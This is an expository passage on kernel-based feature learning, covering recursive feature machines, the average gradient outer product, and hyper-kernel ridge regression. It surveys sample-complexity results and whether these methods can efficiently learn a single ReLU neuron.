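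They chose this matrix because of a conjecture that, for a trained neural network layer with weight matrix W, WᵀW is roughly proportional to the average gradient outer product with respect to the layer's input. For a single ReLU neuron the proportionality is exact, because its gradient is w wherever it is active and zero elsewhere. For deep networks trained on the 121 datasets, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues describe the conjecture in *FACT* as an educated guess that lacks a theoretical basis. The algorithm's performance does not depend on whether the conjecture is true.

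### How many examples reveal the direction

A kernel fit can reveal the relevant directions with far fewer examples than it needs to predict well. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proves this for targets that are polynomials of fixed degree in a few unknown directions. With d^(p+δ) examples, for δ between 0 and 1, kernel ridge regression learns only the part of the target up to degree p. If that part varies in every relevant direction, the leading eigenvectors of M converge to those directions as d grows.

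One test target is z + He_4(z)/√24, with z = v·x. Fitting it with a fixed kernel takes about d⁴ examples, or 100 million for d = 100, but slightly more than d examples are enough to estimate v from M. In experiments with d = 100, the estimate of v was accurate while the test error was still large, and further rounds improved both.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are random bits rather than Gaussian, and that no single bit dominates the relevant directions. Zhu and colleagues prove that the first update stretches the relevant directions relative to the others, but their proof does not extend to the final prediction. For the target above, with d^1.5 examples and d = 100, the stretch factor is about 2. They conjecture that the second fit then behaves as if the dimension had fallen, here from 100 to about 56, so one update may not be enough.

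A simpler version does have a guarantee for the final prediction. In *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025) keep only the diagonal of M, so the method can reweight individual coordinates but not arbitrary directions. They also draw new data in each round. For the target x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1·x_2·x_3 on random bits, slightly more than d examples are enough to learn the linear part. That part identifies the three relevant bits, and the next fit learns the whole function. A fixed kernel needs about d³ examples, which is 8 million for d = 200.

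The bits that some targets depend on can be learned in stages, with each learned term helping to identify the next. If every stage adds only one new bit, the reweighted kernel needs about √d examples, compared with about d for the best cited guarantee for neural networks. If some stage adds two or more bits, the network's guarantee is better by a factor of √d. The theorem does not cover a typical ReLU neuron, which depends on all d coordinates.

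*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for linear predictors, reusing the same data in every round does not make errors build up. With n examples, the error in the learned feature matrix is of order √(d/n) in every round. With unlimited data, the first update finds the relevant directions exactly, and later updates only change their weights. But a linear predictor cannot fit the kink of a ReLU.

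### Choosing the directions by minimizing the loss

One can also treat the directions as parameters and choose them to minimize the training error, instead of computing M from gradients. *Learning Multi-Index Models with Hyper-Kernel Ridge Regression* (Huang, Labarrière and colleagues, 2025) uses a kernel k(Bx, Bx'), where the matrix B maps x to a few dimensions. The method chooses B and the predictor together to minimize the squared error plus a penalty on the predictor's norm.

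Suppose the target depends on q directions and the kernel k has s continuous derivatives. For bounded inputs and labels, the loss of the minimizer exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most a constant times

d·q·n^(−θζ), for any ζ < s/(q + s),

where θ is at most 1 and measures how well the kernel suits the target. For one direction, s = 2 and θ = 1, halving this bound takes about 2.8 times as much data. For arbitrary functions of 100 variables with two derivatives, the best possible rate requires 67 million times as much.

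The assumptions allow a ReLU neuron with a bias if k is rough enough. A Matérn kernel with a single derivative has θ = 1 for a function with a kink, so the bound falls almost like 1/√n. *Enhanced Feature Learning via Regularisation* (Follain and Bach, 2024) gets a similar rate with a kernel that averages over learned directions. In one dimension, its predictors can be any functions whose slope has a finite mean square, including a ReLU on a bounded range. Up to logarithms, the excess loss is of order √(d/n) or n^(−1/6), whichever is smaller.

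Both results describe the best choice of directions, which an algorithm may not find because the minimization is non-convex in B. Huang and colleagues prove that their two algorithms converge to a point where the gradient vanishes, but that point may not be the minimum, and in experiments one of the algorithms sometimes got stuck. The convergence proof also requires an analytic kernel such as the Gaussian, which produces only smooth functions, so the two theorems do not together cover a ReLU neuron.

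### Can such a method learn the hard neuron?

The lower bounds for fixed features do not apply to any of these methods, because their kernels depend on the labels.

None of the theorems on recursive feature machines covers the hard neuron, because they assume polynomial or linear targets. But a procedure with only two fits is easy to analyze. It first fits a linear function to the labels, which gives a direction w close to v, and then fits the labels with a kernel that depends only on w·x. This is the same idea as a recursive feature machine, with a linear kernel in the first round and a richer one in the second.

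Sampling errors in the linear fit tilt w slightly away from v. For Gaussian inputs, exact labels, ‖v‖ = 1 and b ≥ 0, this tilt adds at most about 0.18·d/n to the squared error. In the same setting with d = 100 and b = 0, 10,000 examples bring w to within about 3.4 degrees of v. If the second fit uses 10,000 new examples, the squared error is about 0.002, compared with 0.0113 for a rotation-invariant kernel.

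To reach the squared error in Kamath and colleagues' theorem, 1/(392d⁶), the first fit needs about 71·d⁷ examples. The second needs piecewise linear functions of w·x with kinks about 0.7/d² apart, which means roughly 300,000 kinks for d = 100. Both numbers are polynomial in d, so choosing the kernel once, based on the labels, is enough to close the exponential gap for this neuron.

Like gradient descent, the same procedure fails on the sawtooth function from the lower-bound proof, because its first fit contains almost no information about the direction.
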